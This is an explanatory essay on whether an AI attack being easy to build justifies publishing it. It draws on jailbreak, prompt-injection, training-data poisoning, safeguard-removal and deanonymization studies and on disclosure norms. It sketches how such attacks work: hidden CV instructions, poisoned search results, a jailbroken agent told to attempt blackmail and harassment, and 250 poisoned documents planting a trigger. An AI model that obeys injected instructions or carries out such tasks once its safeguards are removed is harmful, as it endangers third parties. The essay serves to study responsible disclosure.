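# Does it matter how hard an AI attack is to build when deciding whether to publish it?

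## What counts as an attack, what makes it difficult, and what publishing releases

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters and monitoring to catch what the training misses. Some security researchers test these safeguards by trying to get past them. Others test how much harm a person could do to third parties with an AI system's help. Both kinds of research produce working attacks, and a researcher who has one must decide how much of it, if any, to publish. The choice is awkward because the same paper can help a developer fix a weakness and help a criminal exploit it. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that the attack was so easy to build that releasing it changes little. Whether that is a good reason depends on what "attack", "difficult" and "publish" mean, and each of these words can mean more than one thing.

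### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with AI systems

An attack can be a method that makes an AI system do what its makers tried to prevent, or a use of an AI system to harm other people.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes what an attacker has to control. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, requires only the ability to send the model text. For example, a user might get an answer to a refused request by presenting it again as part of an academic study. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests.

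Some other attacks need control of the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and train it a little further until it stops refusing. Hidden instructions need control of a document that the model will read. A job applicant might put invisible text in a CV, which the recruiter's AI assistant then follows as if the recruiter had typed it. This works, Vassilev and colleagues explain, because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Data poisoning needs control of some of a model's training data. In *Why I attack*, an essay on his own publishing decisions, the security researcher Carlini (2024) describes a case that cost under $100. He and his co-authors bought lapsed web domains that public lists of training images still pointed to, which let them supply any images they liked to anyone who trained on those lists.

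In attacks that use AI systems, the victim is usually someone who had no part in building the model. In personalised phishing, for example, a model writes to each employee of a company, mentions that person's real projects, and asks for a password. Models can also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Writing one used to take an expert. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that engineers at the AI company Anthropic with no formal security training asked the company's model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

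A single crime can involve both kinds of attack, since a phisher whose chatbot refuses to help needs a jailbreak first. But publishing them reveals different things. A jailbreak paper reveals a weakness in particular AI systems, and the developers of those systems are the ones who can respond. A phishing demonstration shows what a model can do for someone who may already have access to it, and much of the response has to come from email providers, employers and recipients.

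### Difficulty of discovery and difficulty of use

The difficulty of discovery is the skill, time and money someone would need to devise the attack without the publication. The difficulty of use is the skill, time and money needed to carry it out once a description, code or tool is available. People who call an attack "easy" often don't say which they mean, and the two can differ greatly.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who controls part of a model's training data can plant a word or phrase that later acts as a universal jailbreak. The attacker has to get material into the data before training begins, and an outsider is unlikely to guess the phrase. But anyone who knows the phrase can use it just by typing it, so a researcher who discovered and published it would remove nearly all of the difficulty.

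Conversely, someone may know how to train a model that writes fake news but be unable to pay for the training. A paper that explains the idea wouldn't help this person, but with a copy of the trained model they could generate fake news without having to train one themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, work out on this basis who gains most from a publication. Very capable attackers gain little because they could have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable gain little because they cannot apply what they read. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". The size of this zone varies. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publication helps even the strongest attackers. In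 the "script kiddie" case, named after security slang for people who run others' tools without understanding them, almost anyone can apply the knowledge, so the zone includes the least skilled. A trigger phrase printed in a paper would come close to combining both cases, since very few people could have discovered it and almost anyone could use it.

Once an attack has been found, it is also easy to underestimate how hard it was to find. Carlini and colleagues describe a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which Anthropic's model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but they write that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. That total also covered several dozen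 other findings, so it is not exactly the cost of finding this one flaw. A researcher who judges an attack easy because the final version took an afternoon is similarly leaving out the search that led to it.

### What a publication can contain

Publication is a matter of degree. Shevlane and Dafoe write that an AI researcher may separately release or withhold basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. For attacks, such materials can be ranked roughly from least to most usable.

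| What the researcher releases | What a would-be attacker still has to supply |
|---|---|
| The fact that the attack works | The method, though the attacker now knows that one exists |
| Its cost and success rate | The method, with a better idea of whether the search is worth the money |
| The method, described in words | The skill to turn the description into something that runs |
| The code, with any data it needs | Equipment, and enough skill to run the code and adapt it |
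| A finished tool or an altered model | A target |

A partial release discloses that an attack works, and perhaps its cost and results, but withholds the method, code, data or model. A recent example is *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations. It named the general strategies that had worked, all of them already familiar from earlier papers, but withheld the exact prompts because its author judged that precise wording would help abusers more than researchers. Other researchers could ask for the prompts directly. The author did not notify the companies whose models had failed, because the study had identified no new technical weakness.

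A publisher can release even less than the table's first row describes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. Until the company has told the software's maintainers about a flaw, the entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the report. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but anyone can check that the hash matches the report once it is published. This lets a researcher establish a claim to a finding while giving an attacker practically nothing. The ledger adds the flaw's status and severity once the maintainers have the report, and the project's name only after the agreed delay. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

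The rungs are not equally far apart, and the distances change. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into running code, which narrows the gap between releasing a method and releasing the code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and found that 36% came without usable code. Some of that missing code probably reflects neglect rather than caution, since the survey's count included broken links and repositories containing only a cover note.

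### Added harm

What the researcher needs to estimate is the added harm: the harm that occurs because of a publication and would not have occurred without it. Some authors call it marginal risk. If *H*₁ is the harm to expect from the attack after publication and *H*₀ the harm to expect if the researcher keeps quiet, then

added harm = *H*₁ − *H*₀.

An attack can therefore do a great deal of damage while its publication adds very little, because the damage was coming anyway.

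The number of attackers that publishing adds depends on both kinds of difficulty and on the level of release, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 100 people would like to misuse a model. Ten could devise the attack alone, another 40 could run it if they had the code, and the remaining 50 could not run it even with the code. Publishing the code adds up to 40 attackers. If only 15 of those 40 could work from a written description, publishing the method alone adds 15. A finished tool might add all 90 who could not have devised the attack. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 could devise it alone. Then no release can add more than ten. Researchers have this second situation in mind when they say that anyone could have built the attack. The number of attackers is only a rough measure of harm, since one competent attacker may do more damage than 40 clumsy ones.

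Even if attackers would have found the method themselves six months later, the harm they do with it in those six months is harm added by publication. Any harm that publication prevents, for instance by prompting a fix, is a benefit to weigh against the added harm.

There is disagreement about what belongs in *H*₀. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the ways an attacker might get the knowledge without the publication. They name three: discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, and reading it in someone else's paper. They would leave the third out of the decision. A researcher should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise every team can justify publishing by saying that another team will.

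Carlini recounts an attack that recovered part of a commercial OpenAI model for a few hundred dollars. Another team discovered the same attack independently and published it a week after his team did. By the plain definition, the first paper could add only about a week's worth of harm. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, all of the harm counts, since both teams could have held back. Little was at stake here because OpenAI had a fix in place before the first paper appeared. The plain definition is the right one for predicting what a single publication will do, while Shevlane and Dafoe's test is better suited to setting a rule for many researchers. A good deal of confusion comes from using one definition for the other's purpose.

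### Full and coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers had argued about these choices for decades before AI researchers faced them, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field. *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* is a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle flaws. It describes two extremes, telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone anything, and says that neither is best for society. Anyone choosing a course between them has to decide how much to release, to whom, and when.

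CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines full disclosure, the most open approach, as immediately publishing everything about a flaw, including a proof of concept, which is a working example of how to exploit it. The software's maker typically gets less than a day's warning, or none. Supporters argue that users deserve to know about flaws in their products and that publicity forces makers to act. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first, and they agree on a date to publish together, usually without every technical detail. If they cannot agree on a date, the process may end in full disclosure.

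The two camps have been arguing for a long time. The magazine Government Technology reported on the reaction to CERT's policy of withholding information for 45 days while vendors worked on a fix. Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT replied that far more people suffer from the malicious use of exploits than benefit from their availability. Both arguments were about added harm, but Paller assumed that attackers already had the knowledge or would soon get it, while CERT assumed that many of them would not.

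A 90-day delay before publishing a flaw became common, but it is now shrinking. Since 2021 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and 30 more for the fix to reach users. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls that timetable "clearly insufficient" now that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster. Project Zero will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a similar cut, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

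AI researchers adopted these norms unevenly. OpenAI described its staged release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Carlini writes that when he began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, he saw little point in formal disclosure because hardly anyone was using the models. When he and his colleagues later found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI the full 90 days. He publishes other attacks immediately, when no fix is possible and delay would only expose more people.

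His practice does not seem to be typical. None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed reported coordinated disclosure, and about half did not discuss ethics at all. They attribute the lack of reported disclosure partly to the choice of targets, many of which were older public models or models the researchers had trained themselves. The survey left out papers that had appeared only as preprints. Many attack papers appear as preprints, so the survey is weaker evidence about recent work on jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice wherever there is someone to notify, and saying so in the paper.

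## The case that publishing an easy attack adds little harm

The claim that publishing an attack adds little harm, because anyone who wanted it could easily have built it, is the ease argument. In most papers it takes up a sentence or two of the ethics statement and leaves out several steps. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who would misuse the attack are able to build it without the publication.
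2. They would build it, or get it from someone who had.
3. Publication therefore gives it to them only a little sooner, and gives it to few people who would otherwise have gone without.
4. Developers, users and governments gain from knowing that the attack works.

If the first three premises are true, the added harm is close to zero, and even a modest benefit to defenders justifies publishing.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that attackers *would* build the attack. A researcher can give good evidence that they could, for instance by reporting that it took one person a weekend and a rented computer. But this doesn't show whether criminals have thought of the attack, want it, or would spend a weekend on it. The earlier limit of ten added attackers out of 100 was based on the assumption that all 90 who could devise the attack would build it. If only 20 of them would have, a finished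 tool could add as many as 80.

Some researchers argue instead that the attack, or something like it, is already circulating. This is usually a better argument, because it relies on what somebody has done rather than on a prediction about attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe are still wary of it. They hold that researchers should not justify publishing by counting on another team to publish, and they apply the same rule here. Otherwise, a series of papers could release a dangerous method in small steps, each adding little to the one before. But the rule seems too strict for material that is already public, because no policy can withdraw it.

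### GPT-2, Grover and the Brown students

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. GPT-2 was a tool that others might use in an attack rather than an attack itself, but most of the ease argument came up in the dispute about it.

A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and help others guard against it. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Rowan Zellers of the Grover team, report three justifications for releasing it: malicious actors would find it easy to build their own model, knowledge of the attack helps people prepare defences, and secrecy is a poor form of security. The team published the code for building the model and its dataset, but for several months researchers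 had to email the team to get the larger model's weights. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) also sketched a system in which outsiders could study code from a smaller model and reviewers could vote on whether to release the trained weights. The proposal for a vote suggests that Zellers was not sure that release made no difference.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. Later, defending the immediate release of his own team's model, he wrote that such models were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because researchers need access to the tools to guard against misuse. This later argument relies on the benefit to defenders, so it would hold even if the model had been hard to build.

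Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show by experiment that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters, but not the full model, which had 1.5 billion. The students trained their own copy of the full model and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019) observe that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. They argue that if two students could do it, a malicious actor could too, so partial publication was futile.

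The replication is good evidence that people with some training in machine learning could build such a model, but weak evidence that anyone producing fake news was going to. The replication also made such models easier to build. OpenAI had not released its training data, so the students assembled a substitute, which they called OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month. Nearly all of those downloads were presumably harmless, but anyone who wanted to train a similar model after 2019 could skip one of the laborious steps.

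Gokaslan also compared GPT-2 with software flaws, which he said are often published after a delay of only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed this comparison too readily. Software contains a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker is fairly likely to find a flaw without help. An AI researcher needs separate evidence to assume that an attacker is also fairly likely to find a new method without help.

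### Automated jailbreaks in 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known statement of the ease argument for an attack on AI systems. The paper showed how to generate jailbreaks automatically, using a program that searched for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model comply. The search needed access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models, but many of the resulting strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret.

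When Andy Zou and his colleagues released "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" in 2023, they published everything, including the code. Their ethics section says that the techniques "are straightforward to implement", had already appeared in similar forms in the literature, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted harmful content from language models. Because handmade jailbreaks were already widespread, they judged the direct incremental harm to be "small for the time being". They had told the companies whose models they attacked before publishing, and expected the paper's specific examples to stop working.

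Later uses of the argument are often less carefully worded. "Any dedicated team" is a much smaller group than "anyone". "Ultimately" leaves open how long the team would take, and any harm done in the meantime counts as added harm, though other groups did report similar attacks that year. "For the time being" makes the judgement temporary, and the section's reason is that the risks would grow as people began to let language models take actions without supervision.

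The comparison with handmade jailbreaks is less convincing. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues explain that handmade jailbreaks take a lot of effort to design and that companies can often patch them easily. Their own method could produce a virtually unlimited number, and they doubted whether companies could ever fully fix the weakness. An attacker who already had a few handmade jailbreaks would therefore gain something from the paper. The better reason to think the paper added little harm in 2023 is that a chatbot without safeguards could not yet help a criminal very much, however good the jailbreak was or however hard it was to build.

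The published strings may also have been less useful than they looked. Another team tried five of them on two models and found them brittle. But the team called its test preliminary, and anyone with the code could generate more strings.

### Lermen's three disclosure statements

That other team included Simon Lermen, who has had to decide several times how much of an attack to release. In the first case, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safeguards from an open-weight model made by Meta (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). They used low-rank adaptation, a retraining method that freezes the model's own parameters and adjusts a small number of extra ones. The project took one graphics processor and less than $200, and a single engineer did most of the work.

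The team put 783 harmful requests in seven categories to both versions of the model. The original refused 618 and the altered one refused 3. The retraining hardly changed the model's scores on two standard tests of general ability. The team counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, which can miss some refusals, but not enough to explain so large a drop.

Their disclosure statement treats two risks separately. The first is that somebody might get hold of the altered model, so the team gave the weights to no one outside the group. They thought even a leak would do limited harm, because other people had already released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task, and those versions answered the large majority of the harmful requests the team tried. The second risk is that somebody might repeat the work. The team withheld the dataset and the exact method to make that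 harder, because they thought "knowing the basic concept, cost, and results is enough" to convince readers. They accepted that the post might still inspire imitators, and some readers objected even to publishing this much.

The second statement came in April 2024, when Lermen described an agent built on Cohere's open-weight model in *Creating unrestricted AI Agents with Command R+*. An agent is a model connected to tools, in this case web search, a browser and email, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. He used a jailbreak to stop it from refusing, then told it to find damaging information about a person, attempt blackmail, and harass Lermen himself. All the messages went to his own accounts. The agent never refused, but its work was mediocre. He thought that a web search would have turned up the same damaging information fairly quickly, and that a blackmail victim who asked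 intelligent questions would probably have defeated it. He withheld the exact method and the code that connected the model to its tools "in order to discourage misuse", but predicted that others would get similar results.

A month later he built a more capable agent on Meta's Llama 3, using a newer method that other researchers had discovered for removing refusals. This time he argued that the material was already public. An anonymous user had uploaded a version of Llama 3 altered in the same way, and working agent code was available in open repositories. He acknowledged that a post like his might inspire misuse, but thought the open-source community was moving very fast without him. He added that stronger models would lower the barrier further.

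The May statement is the best supported of the three. In April he was predicting what others would do, but in May he could point to an uploaded model, which shows that at least one stranger had removed the safeguards.

### How far the authors trusted the argument

If the ease argument is right, a researcher has no safety reason to withhold anything. Hiding a method that attackers can and will rebuild protects nobody, and it stops other researchers from checking the work. A researcher who withholds a method to prevent misuse must therefore believe that some would-be attackers could not rebuild it or would not bother. Lermen's team plainly believed this in 2023. They accepted the ease argument enough to think that a leak of their model would be tolerable, but they still did not release the model or the recipe.

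Withholding doesn't show that they thought the argument worthless, because they gave up very little by doing it. They wanted to persuade Meta to stop releasing the weights of powerful models, and the price and the refusal counts were enough for that. A small doubt about the argument is sufficient reason to take a precaution with so little downside, so their decision shows that they had some doubt but not how much.

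Lermen and his colleagues also had a different purpose from the Brown students. The students argued that because anyone could copy GPT-2, OpenAI gained nothing by withholding it. Lermen and his colleagues argued that because anyone could strip the safeguards from a released model, developers should not release it: "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". The two positions are compatible, because stripping safeguards from Llama 2 was easy only because Meta had already done the difficult work of training the model. Whether an attack counts as easy depends on what the attacker is assumed to have at the start.

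### Ethics statements in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still use the ease argument, and they differ in how much they release on the strength of it.

*Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of quantum-resistant cryptography, describes an attack in which a plausible note about compatibility persuades an AI agent to remove one algorithm from a list. The paper releases the notes, arguing that withholding them would prevent anyone from verifying the main result while "doing little to raise the cost of the attack". The ease argument is at its most persuasive here because the notes are short, ordinary prose that any reader could write after hearing the idea.

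*Blind Compliance* (2026) compares one well-known jailbreak with the techniques of coercive control in abusive relationships, and prints the jailbreak's text. The jailbreak's creator had already published it and taken credit for it, and jailbreaks of this kind circulate widely among enthusiasts. The comparison was new, however, so the authors could not justify publishing it on the same grounds and had to judge who would use it. They considered whether it might help people write better jailbreaks, and decided it was more likely to help security researchers, who know less about jailbreaks than the enthusiasts do.

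The argument applies less well to the attack in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). Mamba is a language model design that compresses the text a model has read into a running summary. The attack is a short phrase that overwrites this summary, so the model loses what came before. The researchers released their code and data, arguing that secrecy would leave developers unaware of threats that "determined adversaries could independently discover". Some of the phrases are plain English that an ordinary chatbot user could have written. These badly impaired a small Mamba model but barely affected a much larger hybrid model on the same test. The hybrid model did fail on a phrase that the researchers had optimised using access to a model's internals, so the version that worked on the larger model was also harder to discover.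 The stakes here are modest, and the researchers have since built a detector that catches most such phrases.

Li (2026) makes the same argument in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. She used AI agents with web search to identify scientists who had given interviews on the understanding that their names would be removed. She calls the marginal risk of publication limited because the tools are widely available and the attack takes no advanced skill, so motivated attackers may already have discovered it. But she also treats this ease as a reason to withhold detailed prompts, "particularly given the attack's low barrier to execution".

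Li's two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of difficulty. She says that motivated attackers could work the method out, so discovery is easy for them. She also says that the barrier to execution is low, so almost anybody could carry out the attack with the prompts, including people without the motivation to work anything out. Motivated attackers would therefore learn little that is new from the paper, and the prompts would mostly help people who wouldn't have worked out the method themselves.

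*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a larger study of the same threat, states the reasoning more openly. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the obvious identifiers from their profiles, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent correctly named 226 of them, at $1 to $4 a profile, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the success rate would be lower in a real attack.

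Lermen and colleagues write that "any moderately sophisticated actor can already do what we do", and that future models will put the attack within reach of practically everyone. Yet they withheld the agent, the prompts and the code, saying that release would "needlessly make it trivial" to attack people who really are anonymous. They also say they wanted to document the threat while it was still "nontrivial to execute". In their view, then, the attack was easy for moderately sophisticated actors but still hard for less sophisticated ones, and they chose to tell the latter as little as possible. They also withheld the dataset, because it consisted of real people's profiles.

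Partial release works only if what remains hidden is hard to reconstruct from what is public. *ADVERSA* withheld its successful prompts, but its list of public releases includes the attacker model, a version of Llama that its author trained to write such prompts. The model may be more useful to an abuser than the prompts would have been, because it can write new ones when developers' responses make the old ones out of date.

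*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) withholds some material without making any claim about how easy its attack is to build. The attack planted false documents among the search results of AI research assistants. The documents supported one another, which led the assistant to investigate the false story further and include it in its report. With five planted documents per question, about a quarter of the report's content, weighted by how much each type of claim was likely to influence a reader, matched the false story. The paper justifies publication by the needs of defenders and includes a defence that roughly halved the contamination. It withholds the finished documents and the scripts for producing them, to limit "the marginal capability gain to adversaries", but prints templates of the instructions used to write the documents.

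*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests for AI systems, advises against complete openness as a default. It proposes that researchers ask whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This question would sort most of these cases, and it is better than asking whether the attack is easy because it applies separately to each thing a researcher might release. For example, the notes in *Nothing Breaks* save an attacker a few minutes, while Lermen's code would have saved some people weeks and given others something they could never have built.

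### Poisoning, where the hard step may lie elsewhere

An attack can have one easy step and one hard step, and a publication may address only one of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

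The team trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

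Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, defended publishing it in October 2025. It conceded that the result might encourage people to try the attack, but its main reply was that the hard part for an attacker had always been getting chosen material into a developer's training set at all, not producing enough documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. The attacker also has to design a poison that survives the later stages of training. Defenders would learn from the result that they need methods for catching a small, fixed number of bad documents. They also have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poison.

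Anthropic argues that publication adds little because the attack remains hard, which is almost the opposite of the ease argument's premise that the attack is already easy. Anthropic also could not have said that anyone might have discovered the result, since finding it took the largest set of poisoning experiments anyone had run. But writing 250 documents is trivial for anyone who knows that 250 may be enough.

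The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to get material into a training set, which the study did not test. Carlini's purchase of lapsed web domains suggests that it can be cheap, at least for image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. If an attacker can control a few hundred pages for $100 but not a few million, the number of documents matters, and learning that a few hundred may be enough could make an attack that looked hopeless seem worth trying. The harm from this paper is probably still small, because the planted behaviour was only gibberish and the team did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviour.

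## The case that an easy attack can still do harm once published

The ease argument leaves out the differences in skill, money and patience among would-be attackers. An attack that one of them could devise in a weekend may be beyond another. A critic can therefore accept that many people could build an attack and still object to publishing it, because publication helps those who couldn't.

### Questions about attackers and defenders

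Shevlane and Dafoe make this objection systematically. They first ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. One capable criminal who sells a tool can equip hundreds who could never have written it, so an attack that is hard to devise may already be widespread.

They warn against considering only the strongest attackers when answering this question. In the dispute over GPT-2, for example, governments that run disinformation campaigns might have employed people who could build such a model themselves, so publication would have given them little. But many other potential abusers had less talent and computing power, and a fair estimate has to count them too.

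Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. Criminals may not follow research or may not understand it. A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or it may leave the reader to find money, equipment and know-how. Even knowledge meant for defence can help an attacker. The Grover team built a detector for machine-written news and used it to filter the articles Grover generated. The articles that got past the filter were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could therefore pick out the fakes least likely to be caught.

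Defenders, like attackers, may already know about a weakness or may be unable to act on the news. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether publication will lead more people to work on a solution, and whether an effective and affordable one exists. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, which might still justify publishing a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

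### A worked example

People in the "Goldilocks zone" can use an attack but could not have devised it. If *D* people could devise the attack on their own and *U* people could use it after a release, the release adds *U* − *D* attackers. The figures below are invented. They compare an attack that is hard to devise with one that is easy to devise, assuming 10,000 people are willing to misuse each.

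| | Hard attack | Easy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Could build it alone | 100 | 2,500 |
| Could use it with the paper | 300 | 2,700 |
| Could use it with the code | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Attackers added by the paper | 200 | 200 |
| Attackers added by the code | 2,900 | 1,500 |

Publishing the paper adds 200 attackers in both cases, although 25 times as many people could have built the easy attack on their own. Publishing the code adds fewer attackers for the easy attack than for the hard one, but 1,500 is still a large number. The result depends on the gap between discovery and use, and a researcher who shows that 2,500 people could build an attack has measured only the discovery side.

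When an attack is easy to build, publishing it can help only a limited number of people, here at most 7,500. That limit is reassuring only when nearly everyone who wants the attack could build it without the publication.

Of Shevlane and Dafoe's two extreme cases, the "Einstein case" lowers *D* almost to zero, and the "script kiddie" case raises *U* towards 10,000. If the easy attack were published as a tool that all 10,000 could run, it would add 7,500 attackers, far more than the code for the hard attack would. The insight behind an attack helps skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves, while the code helps less skilled ones, because the skilled could have rebuilt it from the paper.

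*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar argument about biosecurity. It argues that an easily discovered danger is safe to share widely if the likely abusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already. If the likely abusers are numerous and unsophisticated, publishing it is risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own. Fraud, harassment and blackmail attract many unskilled people, so the second case probably describes much of the misuse of AI.

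Difficulty of use can also hold people back long after a method is public. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) note in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* that researchers could generate fairly good photographs of faces for well over a year before websites let anyone produce one instantly. The websites suited people who set up fake accounts, who had previously copied photographs of real people and risked exposure through a reverse image search. By contrast, three years after the invention of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video, nobody had turned it into an easy product, which they think made harmful use vastly less likely. They don't count cases of misuse for either technique, so the comparison illustrates the effect of difficulty but doesn't measure it. They also point out that the move to easy use is rarely reversed, because a technique is much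 harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to abuse.

Some researchers already release the tools for an attack but not the finished prompts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an automated method for generating jailbreaks. Its ethics statement announces the release of the code and trained models because the method is "structurally straightforward", but not of a collection of finished prompts, since using those takes no technical skill or computing power. This distinction is right, but the code and trained models also reduce the skill an attack requires, because anyone able to run them can produce prompts without understanding how the method works.

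Counting the added attackers overstates the harm in some cases. An extra 200 people triples the number who can use the hard attack but increases the number who can use the easy one by only 8%. If the newcomers compete for the same victims as the 2,500 people who could already use the easy attack, or if defenders already guard against those people, the newcomers may do little additional harm. This supports the ease argument for spam, which filters already block in bulk. It is much weaker support for blackmail or stalking, where each new attacker tends to bring a new victim.

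### Drawing attention to an attack

The worked example assumes that everyone who could build the attack has already thought of it. Some of Lermen's readers doubted this kind of assumption. When he described his Llama 3 agent in May 2024, one replied that he could surely have waited a day or two for somebody else to do it. The reader accepted that Lermen's contribution was small and possibly useful, but saw no reason for him to be the one to remove that delay. Another commenter compared such work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities to study them. The commenter complained that researchers in both fields justify their papers by saying that a danger exists and that they made it worse to learn how to defend against it.

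In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker must search for the best one. Experts who openly discuss which dangers worry them most do part of that search for the attacker.

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a documented example. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague in April 1999 that the group had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with repeated warnings that they "can be produced simply with easily available materials". He may have been thinking of the US defence secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to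 kill half of Washington. A former CIA director instead traced the group's interest to a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

This one memo is limited evidence about AI attacks, because it concerns a single group and was prompted by warnings that reached far more people than most research papers do. But it shows that calling an attack easy can itself attract people to it. When a researcher writes that anybody could build an attack in a weekend for $200, meaning to reassure the reader, a criminal may take it as a recommendation. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that published results can also help a criminal win over other people. For example, a scammer who wants to try voice cloning may first have to convince a superior that it works well enough to pay for.

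Al-Qaeda's programme failed. Its first scientist never obtained a dangerous strain, and the US-led intervention of 2001 forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. Inspiration achieved little because the work remained hard. But someone who could build an easy attack may be held back only by not having thought of it. Suppose that only 500 of the 2,500 people who could build the easy attack have thought of it, and that the paper reaches everybody. It then adds 2,200 attackers instead of 200. Even if none of the 100 people who could build the hard attack had thought of it, the paper would add only 300 attackers instead of 200. Inspiration is therefore a bigger worry for easy attacks than for hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the ease argument.

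Keeping quiet about an attack can also do harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that avoiding publicity about voice cloning might keep scammers from thinking of it, but that phone companies may not act against faked caller numbers until the public is worried. Concealment can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

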